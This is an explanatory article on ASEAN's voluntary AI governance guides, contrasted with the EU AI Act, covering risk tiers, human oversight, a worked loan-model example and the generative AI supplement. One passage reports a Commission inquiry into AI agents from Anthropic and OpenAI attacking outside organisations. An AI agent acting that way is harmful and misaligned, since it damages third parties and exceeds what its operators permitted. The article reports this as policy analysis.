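# Non-binding regional AI governance frameworks and their influence on global AI safety norms

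## Non-binding rules and the bodies that write them

Non-binding AI governance frameworks are guides, declarations and cooperation agreements in which governments set out how states or companies should handle artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for not following them. Lawyers call these soft law. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states, has relied heavily on soft law, whereas the European Union chose binding law. Since 2024, ASEAN has issued a voluntary guide for companies and governments, a supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and a leaders' declaration that set up a safety network.

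Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people have been illegal in the EU since 2 December 2026 under the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go straight to court. A company that sells such an app risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

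In Southeast Asia, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics describes adoption as "voluntary" and disclaims any intention to replace existing or future laws (ASEAN, 2024). Its supplement on generative AI, which also covers deepfakes, is voluntary for member states too (Juwita, 2025, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*). Ignoring the Guide breaks no rule, so no authority opens a case against a company that does so, though the company may have broken a national law. Vietnam's AI statute, which binds companies regardless of the regional guidance, took effect on 1 March 2026 (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*).

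The contrast is smaller for other products. The EU classes software that screens job applicants as "high-risk", but lawmakers have postponed the heaviest duties for such systems to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Enforcement for providers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products, began in August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began by sending letters asking for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

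### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse to sort these instruments. The standard finer tool comes from political science and international law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break the legal character of a rule into three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach opens the way to legal claims and remedies.
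- **Precision** is the degree to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is the degree to which the parties have given outsiders, such as courts or agencies, the authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary independently. Abbott and colleagues count even binding treaties as soft law if they are so vague that they demand little. In the more common, narrower usage, which fits regional AI frameworks, soft law means written commitments or guidance that states or companies are expected to follow but cannot be legally compelled to. Its defining feature is low obligation, while precision and delegation vary.

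| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide | Low | Middling | Very low |
| Leaders' declaration | Low | Usually low | Low, higher if it creates a body |
| Treaty | High | Varies | Varies, from none to a court |
| EU AI Act | High | Mostly high, with disputed edges | High |

The Guide ranks near the bottom on obligation because it consists of recommendations. It is more precise than its voluntary status might suggest, since it includes a risk-assessment template and graded categories of human oversight as well as broad principles. The older agreement it most resembles is probably the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation in Europe that the signatories drafted with some care but explicitly made non-binding.

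A leaders' declaration has no more legal force than an officials' guide, but it carries more political weight because heads of government endorse it. It is usually less detailed, but it can establish an institution, as ASEAN's leaders did in October 2025 with the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

A treaty can be legally binding without setting precise obligations. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its language mostly encouraged action rather than requiring it, and the precise rules came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. A recent ASEAN example is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a binding trade pact that includes cooperation on AI. Before its signing in November 2026, Philippine trade official Allan Gepty said that AI agreements among members typically concern economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers. Members would negotiate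 the specific programmes once the pact took effect, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

ASEAN and the EU differ most on delegation, as a dispute from October 2026 illustrates. The Commission had asked the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents attacked outside organisations. Some lawyers objected that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may contest that reading, but they cannot simply substitute their own. Under the ASEAN Guide, each company decides for itself what "fairness" requires and whether it has done enough.

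None of the three dimensions measures whether a rule works. Abbott and colleagues deliberately separate legal form from compliance, and they note that a more precise rule is not necessarily more demanding. A limit of 55 miles an hour won't slow drivers who normally do 50, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

### Why governments choose soft law

The most obvious reason to keep rules non-binding is speed. ASEAN recommended adapting its Guide to generative AI in February 2024, and the supplement appeared the following January. By contrast, after more than two decades of negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea, ASEAN and China have provisionally agreed on about four-fifths of the draft paragraphs and have not settled whether the code should be legally binding, according to The Business Times' *亚细安峰会* (2026), a report from that November's summit in Manila.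 The comparison overstates the advantage of non-binding rules, because disputed waters are a much harder subject than corporate AI policy, but it does show how much time the question of legal force can add to a negotiation.

Uncertainty about the technology also favors non-binding rules. ASEAN calls the Guide a "living document" and expects its own bodies to review it periodically. Binding law can also handle uncertainty, usually by pairing a loosely worded rule with a court or agency that clarifies its meaning over time, as happened with European competition law. ASEAN has no comparable court or commission, so a vague binding rule would leave each government to interpret its own duties.

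Governments in the region also have unequal capacity. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos as still in the initial stages of developing and deploying AI, while Singapore already has a testing toolkit and a series of national frameworks. A common legal standard would be either too light for Singapore or too demanding for the others to administer. Voluntary guidance lets all of them sign the same text while the less advanced countries catch up at their own pace. They also give up little sovereignty, because each government keeps the final say over its own law. States value that control highly. Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that companies and civil society now take part in international AI talks, but that states still decide the agenda, the negotiated text and the implementation of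 soft-law commitments.

The last reason is competition for investment, though the evidence for it is thinner. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the Guide "business-friendly" and cited an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could raise the region's GDP by 10–18% by 2030. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada likewise links the voluntary approach to the wish to stay competitive, and mentions reports that EU lawmakers lobbied some ASEAN states in 2023 to adopt stricter rules. These sources establish the motive, but not that light rules attract investment. The Kearney figure estimates what AI as a whole might add to GDP, not what a voluntary regime would add over a binding one. Companies do push back against binding rules. Kashyap recounts that two days before Vietnam's law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for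 an 18-month moratorium, but this request doesn't show that companies would leave the country over the law.

### The objection that soft law avoids commitment

Critics answer that all these advantages exist because the state has not promised anything it can be held to. A government can endorse a guide, collect the diplomatic credit and change nothing at home. Vague wording makes this easier, because when no outside body interprets a norm, the actors it is meant to govern interpret it themselves.

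When ASEAN's Guide came out, the US-ASEAN Business Council predicted in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* that its effectiveness would depend on how closely member states drew on it in their national strategies. More than two years later, *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) still described adoption and enforcement as dependent on members' discretion and capacities. The Lowy Institute warns that the approach could become insignificant without follow-through, and proposes a regional review mechanism to check whether members implement the principles consistently. Such a mechanism would slightly increase delegation without changing members' level of obligation.

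The usual defence of non-binding rules is that states keep promises for reasons other than law. They care about their reputation, and they want others to reciprocate. Abbott and colleagues accept this, and in 2000 they left open whether binding form makes a substantial difference in practice. They also observed that states take great care over whether a text binds them, which suggests that states believe it matters. This helps the critics, because governments that insist on the word "voluntary" presumably expect to gain something from it.

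That objection concerns only what ASEAN states owe one another, and a state that avoids commitment abroad may still regulate strictly at home. In an abstract posted by Solum (2026) in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN*, the legal scholar Han-Wei Liu describes the regional guides as a "voluntary normative floor" above which member states follow quite different national approaches, including Vietnam's comprehensive statute and a draft bill in Thailand. Soft law in the region has therefore not prevented hard law in its member states, but the coexistence of the two does not show whether soft law helped to produce any hard law.

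### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's preference for soft law predates AI, and its founding principles favour it. ASEAN adopted its Charter, the treaty that gives the bloc its legal form, in Singapore in November 2007 (ASEAN, 2007), and the Charter took effect in December 2008. In the preamble, members declare respect for "sovereignty, equality, territorial integrity, non-interference, consensus and unity in diversity" (reprinted in ASEAN, 2015). Two of these principles matter most for AI policy. Consensus means that members consult until none of them objects, so a majority cannot outvote a reluctant government. Non-interference means that members stay out of one another's internal affairs, which makes it awkward to inspect how a neighbour regulates its companies, and even more awkward to punish it. A binding AI regime with a regional enforcer would strain both principles in a way that a voluntary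 guide does not.

Proposals on AI typically start with officials. In its 2024 Guide, ASEAN recommended a Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI), with representatives from each member state, to oversee the bloc's initiatives and advise governments that want to use the guidance. This group now leads ASEAN's work on AI policy. The digital ministers are the next level up. They endorsed the Guide at their February 2024 meeting and published the supplement on generative AI at their January 2025 meeting. The heads of state and government, who meet at the ASEAN Summit, are the final level and deal with matters that need the highest political backing, such as the declaration on the safety network. Because consensus applies throughout the process, anything a member state could not accept is removed before a text reaches the leaders.

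AI provisions in trade agreements take a different route, through officials who work mainly on trade. The digital economy pact, for example, went through senior economic officials in May 2026 before it came up for signature in November. Private bodies also look to the working group for guidance. In November 2026 the region's banking associations endorsed the next phase of a project on common AI governance for banks, and according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) they intend to align its roadmap with the WG-AI. The group cannot give banks orders, but it provides them with a common point of reference.

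The number of governments that must agree has recently grown. The 2024 Guide defines ASEAN as a union of ten states, but Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, and the January 2026 reprint of the Charter lists eleven members (ASEAN, 2026). Timor-Leste was not a member when the digital ministers endorsed the Guide, but it now has the same say as Singapore or Indonesia over any revision.

Outside powers such as Japan, China, India and the United States also take part in this system as dialogue partners, which are states or blocs with a formal standing relationship with ASEAN. They meet the members at regular summits and can propose joint programmes, but they have no part in the consensus by which ASEAN adopts its own texts. At the Manila summit, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of ASEAN-China cooperation on AI.

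### Ethics, governance and safety

Regional texts use three terms almost interchangeably, though their meanings differ. **AI ethics** concerns the values that people should respect when they build and use AI, such as fairness and privacy. **AI governance** is the set of laws, standards, company procedures and public bodies that determine who makes decisions about an AI system and who is accountable for it. **AI safety** is the prevention of serious harm caused by misuse, malfunction or loss of control of AI systems.

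If a bank's lending model turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group, the unfairness is an ethical problem. A rule that the bank must test for bias and name a responsible manager is governance. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or that its developers can no longer reliably shut down, is a safety problem. Governance can address both ethical and safety problems, which is one reason people confuse the terms.

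ASEAN's documents combine governance, ethics and safety. The 2024 text is a guide to "governance and ethics" that includes "security and safety" as one of seven principles, alongside transparency and fairness. In the 2025 supplement, which has the same title, ASEAN (2025) included a section on "frontier and systemic risks", where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Another section covers research on "safety and alignment", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

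The habit extends beyond Southeast Asia. Natorski reviews surveys of ethical principles from around the world. One found agreement on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, and a later one added reliability and safety. In such lists, "safety" is one of several desirable properties of a product. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain used the word for something much graver, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A ministry can sincerely endorse safety in the first sense without taking a position on the second.

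## How the 2024 ASEAN Guide works

The Guide illustrates safety with the example of driverless cars that injure pedestrians. It recommends ordinary engineering precautions: assessing the risks, testing before launch, and making sure that a person can take over or that the system can safely disengage itself. This emphasis suits the intended readers, most of whom run businesses rather than AI laboratories. Around the time of the Guide's release, 80 per cent of surveyed businesses in the region were in the early stages of adopting AI, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. The Guide resembles a management handbook more than a regulation, with principles first, then procedures, and a questionnaire at the end.

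### Scope, principles and components

The Guide covers "traditional AI technologies in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Its list of definitions omits "traditional AI", but a later passage contrasts generative AI with systems that recommend, filter or predict, so credit scoring and a shop's product suggestions are in scope. The boundary is loose, since one of the Guide's case studies describes how Singapore's government approves products that use large language models, which are generative AI.

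ASEAN distinguishes developers, who design or produce a system, from deployers, who put it to use. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer and its vendor is the developer, while a bank that builds its own model is both. Most of the advice concerns deployers, who choose where the system operates and deal with the people it affects. Seven principles apply throughout:

- Transparency and explainability: deployers tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, and can give reasons for the result in terms those people understand.
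- Fairness and equity: deployers test regularly for bias and correct what they find, so that the system does not deepen existing discrimination.
- Security and safety: deployers assess risks before launch and protect the system against attacks, such as tampering with its training data.
- Human-centricity: systems benefit people and do not manipulate them, for instance through default settings that work against the user.
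- Privacy and data governance: companies collect data lawfully, take only what they need and control who has access to it.
- Accountability and integrity: deployers answer for what their systems decide, and staff document and correct errors.
- Robustness and reliability: the system gives consistent results and copes with faulty or unexpected input.

The 2024 ASEAN Guide acknowledges limits to explainability. A bank's fraud-detection system can stay confidential, because explaining it in detail would help fraudsters evade it. Some models are also "black boxes" whose reasoning even experts struggle to explain. For these, the Guide accepts substitutes, such as evidence that the model gives the same answer in identical cases. This evidence is useful to engineers, but it does not tell customers why they were refused.

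The Guide has four components for turning its principles into company procedure. The first, internal governance, sets out who is responsible. ASEAN suggests a committee with members from law, ethics, technology and other fields, and a process for escalating risky cases to it. It accepts that small firms may find a committee too burdensome. Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, sends all its AI-related decisions through a management committee that includes its security, data protection and risk officers.

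Operations management, the longest component, follows a system through five stages: defining the problem, collecting data, building the model, checking its results and running it. Companies assess the risks before they collect any data. Gojek, an Indonesian company that offers transport, payments and other services through one app, tests each new model on a fixed set of data before release to prevent a bad version from harming customers. Communication with stakeholders covers what deployers tell users and staff about the system, and how users and staff can complain. The remaining component, the level of human involvement in decisions, has the most direct effect on how a system runs.

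### From a risk rating to human oversight

A company first rates how severe the harm from its system could be and how likely that harm is. ASEAN lets the meaning of "harm" vary by sector, because a wrong diagnosis does very different harm from a wrong shopping suggestion. The rating then determines which of three tiers applies.

| Tier | When it applies | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low severity and low probability | Intervene little, though the company still discloses the AI |
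| Medium | No definition of its own | Keep full or supervisory control, depending on the system and industry |
| High | High severity, high probability or both | Control the system closely, so that it cannot make dangerous decisions alone |

Human control takes three forms. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses a prediction to make a diagnosis. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can take over, as when a driver keeps both hands on the wheel of a car in self-driving mode. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it. ASEAN's example is an online shop that recommends products automatically.

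If severity and probability of harm can each only be high or low, the Guide's risk tiers leave no room for "medium", because "minimal" covers one of the four combinations and "high" covers the other three. A company can get around this by treating both as sliding scales with a middle range, but ASEAN gives no cut-off points. Read literally, the tiers would also make an online shop's recommendation system high-risk if it often made poor suggestions, since it would have a high probability of causing trivial harm. Yet ASEAN presents this kind of system as one that can run without human approval.

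The Guide also ties human oversight to risk tiers only loosely. It recommends a human in the loop "in general" for systems where both the severity and probability of harm are high, and says less about systems where only one of them is. The US-ASEAN Business Council summarised this more simply as a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Two of the Guide's case studies show how organisations fill such gaps with their own criteria. The consultancy EY rates each model as high, medium or low risk after reviewing areas such as ethics, data, privacy and compliance. Singapore's government considers the task and the audience, so it rates a public tool that retrieves facts as riskier than an internal one that polishes text.

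The rating can also be overridden when human review is impractical. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), which Singapore's data protection regulator (PDPC) wrote and ASEAN later took as its model, gives the example of the ride-hailing company Grab, which keeps humans out of the loop because it allocates more than 5,000 trips a minute, too many for staff to review, and a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone. The decision is harder when human review is impractical and the harm is severe. ASEAN mentions high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles, where protection has to come mainly from monitoring and automatic shutdown.

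ASEAN also warns of a "rubber stamping risk" in human review, in which reviewers of a usually accurate system get used to clicking "approve" and miss the occasional error. It asks that reviewers understand the factors behind each recommendation and take the time to judge them. This slows decisions, so the company loses some of the speed it probably bought the system for.

### A loan model in the Annex A template

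Annex A turns all of this into a form for a single AI system. The form has 39 questions in five parts. Each question has a box for the answer, and most come with suggested practices. The following example, including its figures, is hypothetical.

A bank plans to buy a model that decides personal loan applications. In the part on objectives, the bank writes that it wants to cut the wait for a decision from three days to ten minutes and to treat similar applicants alike. It checks that these gains outweigh the costs, including the cost of safeguards, and that the project fits its values and strategy. This check can show early on that a model is a poor fit, for example if the bank's strategy is to lend to people with no credit history but the model learned only from past borrowers.

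For internal governance, the bank has its existing credit-risk committee oversee the model. Business staff set the lending rules and check that the model follows them, while technical staff handle data, security and errors. Loan officers learn to recognise and report ethical concerns.

The third part, on human involvement, matters most. In tests on past applications, the model wrongly refuses 3% of creditworthy applicants. If 20,000 creditworthy people apply each year, 600 of them will be refused a loan they could have repaid. Other customers will get loans they cannot afford. ASEAN tells companies to consider effects on people's livelihoods and whether the harm is reversible. As PDPC points out, a poor credit rating may lead other lenders to refuse the same person, but the applicant can sometimes reverse the decision by supplying more evidence. ASEAN does not say whether a 3% error rate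 counts as a high probability of harm.

The bank decides to let the model approve small loans by itself when the applicant clearly qualifies, while supervisors watch the overall pattern and can suspend the model. A loan officer decides every large loan and every refusal. When a prediction is uncertain, the model flags the case for an officer, as the template suggests. The bank also sets a schedule for retraining the model, an alert for rising default rates and a plan for what to do if the model fails. Another bank could answer the same questions honestly and decide to automate refusals too.

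Operations management takes up 23 of the 39 questions, and 16 of those concern data. The bank asks the vendor where the training data came from and compares them with population statistics. If most past borrowers were salaried city residents, the model's predictions for self-employed farmers may be wrong. The model may also discriminate indirectly, for instance if an applicant's home district correlates with ethnicity. ASEAN advises developers and deployers to avoid using traits such as gender and ethnicity to make decisions, but encourages using them to check results. A bank that deletes data on these traits cannot tell whether its refusals fall mainly on one group.

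ASEAN does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable. One option is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which the recruitment technology company pymetrics followed in a case study in Singapore's framework. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the majority's. A bank that adopted this test and approved 50% of male applicants would have to approve at least 40% of comparable female applicants.

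Other questions in this part deal with the model itself. The bank tests it with faulty input, such as an income with an extra zero, keeps records so that an auditor can retrace a decision, and considers whether an independent team should try to reproduce the results. It also needs to explain decisions to applicants. The ASEAN and Singaporean texts both give a practical example: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

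In the last part, on communication, the bank decides to tell applicants that it uses AI and what role the AI plays. It considers letting them opt out, but that would require running two systems in parallel, so it instead gives everyone a hotline, a way to correct their data and the right to ask for a second officer to review a refusal.

The bank then keeps the completed form on file. ASEAN recommends keeping it for audits and in case someone challenges a decision, but doesn't ask companies to send it to anyone. The template has no scoring system or pass mark. A bank could truthfully answer that it has not tested its model for bias, and the form has no instruction to postpone the launch in that case.

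### What ASEAN took from Singapore

The 2024 ASEAN Guide builds on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which the PDPC first released in January 2019, with a second edition a year later. The second edition came with a compendium of use cases and a self-assessment guide, which the regulator produced with the World Economic Forum, according to PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020). ASEAN states that it adapted Annex A from that self-assessment guide. The main text draws just as much on Singapore's work, but ASEAN does not similarly credit the passages it repeats.

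| Element | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Four | The same four, with the same titles |
| Principles | Two, plus a reference list of twelve | Seven |
| Rating of harm | Severity and probability | The same, plus three risk tiers |
| Stages of development | Three | Five |
| Main readers | Companies that deploy AI at scale | Developers and deployers, including small firms |
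| Audits for a regulator | A separate annex | None |
| Advice to governments | None | Five national and three regional recommendations |

The short descriptions of the four components and the factors for deciding whether customers may opt out are almost word for word the same. ASEAN also repeats the warning that a popular stock-picking algorithm could make investors move as a herd. ASEAN's additions often reflect its wider audience. It advises companies to account for different levels of digital development across the region, limit the energy their systems use and redesign jobs so that AI does not simply replace workers. It also covers open-source models, whose training data a company may know little about.

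ASEAN made the Guide harder to use by deleting an example from the Singaporean text. The example is an online food shop, and the text concludes that no human needs to approve the shop's recommendations, however common errors are, because a bad one does little harm. ASEAN also added the tiers, under which frequent but trivial errors seem to count as high-risk. Keeping the example would have shown companies that low severity alone can be enough reason not to require human approval.

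The deletions on accountability are more significant. Singapore's annex on algorithm audits explains how experts might examine a model at the request of a regulator with authority over the company. ASEAN left this out, perhaps because it has no regional regulator, but several of its members have national regulators that could have used the advice. ASEAN kept the recommendation that companies maintain records for internal and external assessments. It also made a smaller change. PDPC wrote that risk assessments would help companies answer challenges from individuals, businesses "and regulators", and ASEAN replaced the last phrase with "and other stakeholders". This may only be an editor's choice, since regulators appear elsewhere in the Guide.

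Singapore's reference list also includes respect for human rights and "impartial avenues of redress" for people harmed by algorithmic decisions, neither of which is among ASEAN's seven principles. The change is smaller than it looks because PDPC offered the list as optional and said its own framework did not address every item.

ASEAN acknowledges that it also consulted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI while drafting the guide, but does not say which passages came from them. A project page of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a wider range of sources, including American, Chinese, Japanese and British documents and the national strategies or guidelines of five ASEAN members. Many texts may have shaped the general principles, but the procedures came mainly from Singapore's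 voluntary guide, which became, with modest changes, the common text of ASEAN's ten members.

The use cases show the same influence. Three of the six come from Singapore: its education ministry, its Smart Nation Group and the start-up UCARE.AI, which predicts hospital bills. UCARE.AI credits the Singaporean framework for its practices, so its case cannot count as a success of the ASEAN Guide. All six cases describe measures in place before ASEAN published the Guide, and they present the organisations only favourably. They show that organisations can do what ASEAN recommends, but not that the recommendations changed what any of them did.

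### Recommendations to governments

The advice to national governments is mostly about economic development. ASEAN asks them to train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies follow the Guide, and teach citizens about the benefits and risks of AI. None of the five recommendations is to pass an AI law or appoint a regulator, although ASEAN encourages authorities to consult the Guide when they write policy.

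Some of the proposals are specific. Governments could release some of their data for companies to use, or set up "sandboxes" where researchers test new systems under official supervision. They could also build an online marketplace where start-ups tell investors how they follow AI governance principles. The marketplace comes closest to an incentive for compliance, since a start-up that neglected the principles might find it harder to raise money. That would only work if investors cared about the principles and someone checked the start-ups' claims.

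ASEAN made three recommendations at the regional level and has carried out at least two. It set up the working group on AI governance, and it adapted the Guide to generative AI in the 2025 supplement, a task it had called a good first project for the group. The third recommendation was a compendium of cases in which organisations in the region apply the Guide, and its status is less clear. The questionnaire has also become a separate tool. The Responsible AI Roadmap (ASEAN, 2025) lists the launch of a risk impact assessment template among the Guide's key deliverables.

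### What the Guide leaves out

Military AI is outside the Guide's scope, but the wording leaves dual-use technology in doubt. "Non-military or dual-use applications" could mean that the Guide covers products with both civilian and military uses, or that it excludes them along with weapons. A company that sells the same image-recognition software to shopping centres and armies would not know whether the advice applies. The scope also refers to commercial applications, yet ASEAN recommends the Guide to government agencies as well and includes two of them among its cases. The Guide has no separate advice for policing or border control, where the people affected usually cannot choose another provider.

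The Guide has no penalties because it is voluntary, but that doesn't explain every gap. One Asia Lawyers (2026) note that, unlike the EU's AI Act, the Guide neither prohibits any type of system nor defines which ones are high-risk. ASEAN could have listed both without making the text binding. A recommendation that every bank treat loan refusals as high-risk, for example, would have given companies a common starting point and customers something to cite. Without one, two banks that buy the same model can put it in different risk tiers.

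The lack of external incident reporting is another gap that the Guide's non-binding status does not explain. The Guide recommends that companies have incident response plans, document errors and keep the appropriate managers informed, but not that they notify a public authority or warn other users of the same product. If a vendor's model wrongly refused thousands of applicants at one bank, other banks using it might never hear of the fault. Voluntary reporting to the working group would have suited the Guide's approach and given officials some evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

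*From Paper to Practice*, a 2024 study from Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, identifies areas that need more attention and discusses how to make the Guide a stronger safeguard. The Guide currently offers little protection to people harmed by AI systems. In it, ASEAN recommends channels for complaints and considers it reasonable for a person to review fully automated decisions that have a significant effect. It also suggests that developers and deployers divide liability between themselves by contract. The Guide does not mention compensation for customers or an outside body to hear appeals. A loan applicant can ask the bank to review her case, but if the bank stands by a wrong decision, she has to rely on whatever her national law provides.

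## Extending the guidance to generative AI and severe risks

ASEAN published the Expanded Guide in January 2025 to deal with generative AI systems such as chatbots. A bank can test a credit model fairly well before buying it, because the model does one job and produces one kind of output. A chatbot on the same bank's website is harder to check because customers can ask it anything, the bank probably rents the underlying model from a foreign developer, and a wrong answer about interest rates will sound as confident as a right one.

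ASEAN wrote the 2024 Guide mainly for companies and the supplement for regional policymakers. ASEAN says that recommendations to national policymakers "are not included in this exercise". The supplement therefore contains suggestions for what the bloc might do together, but no tasks for national digital ministries. In the conclusion, ASEAN nonetheless asks member states to apply the recommendations voluntarily.

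### Six risks and nine policy areas

The supplement covers six risks that ASEAN had already named in 2024:

- Mistakes and anthropomorphism: a system gives wrong medical advice or writes insecure code, and does so persuasively enough that people believe it.
- Inaccuracy and disinformation: false or misleading content spreads and wears down trust in reliable sources.
- Deepfakes, impersonation and fraud: criminals use realistic fakes and phishing emails to steal identities and confidential data.
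- Intellectual property: developers train on copyrighted works without a legal basis, or a model's output comes too close to an existing work.
- Privacy: a model reproduces personal data from its training, or an employee types company secrets into a chatbot.
- Bias: a model repeats stereotypes from its training data.

ASEAN is fairly relaxed about these risks and believes industry and society already deal effectively with many of them. It weighs them against an economic opportunity of nearly S$6 trillion across the Asia-Pacific through 2038. That estimate comes from the consultancy Accenture, which also supplied one of the four use cases and experts to help with the drafting. Accenture builds generative AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in the technology's adoption.

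The policy advice covers nine areas, with nearly the same names and in the same order as in the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). The foundation, a public-private body that Singapore set up to develop AI testing tools, published the framework with IMDA, the country's digital regulator. Singapore again had a strong position in the drafting. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, IMDA chairs the WG-AI, which developed the Expanded Guide.

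| Area | Action for ASEAN in the Expanded Guide | Further ideas in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold forums on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility | Insurance, indemnities and updated liability law |
| Data | Pool open datasets in regional languages and align data protection | Clarify how privacy law applies to training data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers disclose | Seven disclosure items, and extra oversight above a risk threshold |
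| Incident reporting | Agree on what an incident is and how to handle one | Notify governments and the public, depending on severity |
| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred tools | Accredit independent testers |
| Security | Share threat information and write guidelines on secure design | Little that ASEAN lacks |
| Content provenance | Share methods and collect real examples | Work with publishers and standardise labels for edits |
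| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and safety institutes together | Map the research and test for dangerous abilities |
| AI for public good | Collect use cases and educate the public | Track the carbon footprint of AI |

Singapore's text is also voluntary, but its proposals are more concrete, most clearly on accountability. AI Verify Foundation considers what happens after something goes wrong, and notes that some developers already cover their customers against copyright claims. It also raises the possibility of no-fault insurance, which pays a victim's costs regardless of who caused the harm. ASEAN keeps the idea of dividing responsibilities in advance, as cloud companies do with their customers, but drops the discussion of compensation. The supplement therefore leaves a customer misled by the bank's chatbot no better off than the 2024 Guide left the refused loan applicant.

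### Testing a model in the region's languages

Developers test generative models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, and red teaming, which means attacking the model with hostile prompts to see whether it produces something harmful. The Expanded Guide includes Singapore's Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that runs a model through established benchmarks, generates hostile prompts automatically, and scores the results in a report that managers without technical training can read.

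ASEAN's main proposal is to develop benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures. One established fairness test, BOLD, uses 23,679 prompts about profession, gender, race, religion and politics, and measures the sentiment of each reply. Such a test doesn't show whether a model insults a minority in Myanmar or recognises an insult in Khmer. Local models also need suitable tests, including Vietnam's PhoGPT, which was trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text, and Singapore's SEA-LION, which supports eleven languages used in the region.

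ASEAN also suggests a regional list of preferred evaluation tools, so that companies know which tests are worth paying for. This could save them from proving the same thing differently in each country. But the proposal includes no minimum score or system for deciding who is competent to test. AI Verify Foundation wants accreditation for independent testers, as in finance, and a baseline set of required safety tests. It also says more frankly than ASEAN that benchmarks and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment and that tools for detecting dangerous capabilities are lacking. A bank whose model passes every regional test of bias and accuracy might still not know whether the model helps people plan cyber-attacks.

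### Reporting incidents

The 2024 Guide limited incident reporting to the company itself. The supplement also describes external reports to regulators, customers, users and business partners, "when required or needed". It separates vulnerability reports, which come before any harm occurs, from incident reports, which follow a failure. It suggests that the duty to report should depend on severity.

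ASEAN's recommendation is modest. The region would develop a common understanding of how organisations define, track, document and report incidents, drawing on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Shared definitions wouldn't by themselves give anyone a place to send reports, but they would help countries compare figures and spot faults that affect more than one of them. Countries couldn't do this if one counted every wrong answer and its neighbour counted only injuries.

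AI Verify Foundation describes the reporting process in more detail, drawing on cybersecurity practice. An outside researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, the developer typically has 90 days to fix it, and then the flaw becomes public. For incidents, the foundation suggests that companies share information through trusted centres and notify the authorities where the law requires it. It cites the EU AI Act's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems as a reference point. ASEAN's recommendation does not include an information-sharing centre. Existing data-breach law might already require a report if the bank's chatbot leaked account details, but it might not if the chatbot gave thousands of people bad financial advice. The supplement also does not fill the 2024 Guide's gap in warning other users of the same model.

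### Labels for AI-generated content

Content provenance is information about where a picture, recording or text came from. One way to provide it is watermarking, in which an algorithm embeds a signal that people can't see but a detector can. According to AI Verify Foundation, in 2024 generally only the company that inserted a watermark could read it. Another method, cryptographic provenance, attaches a protected record of the file's origin and subsequent edits. C2PA, a consortium whose members include companies, media organisations and civil society groups, is developing a common standard for such records.

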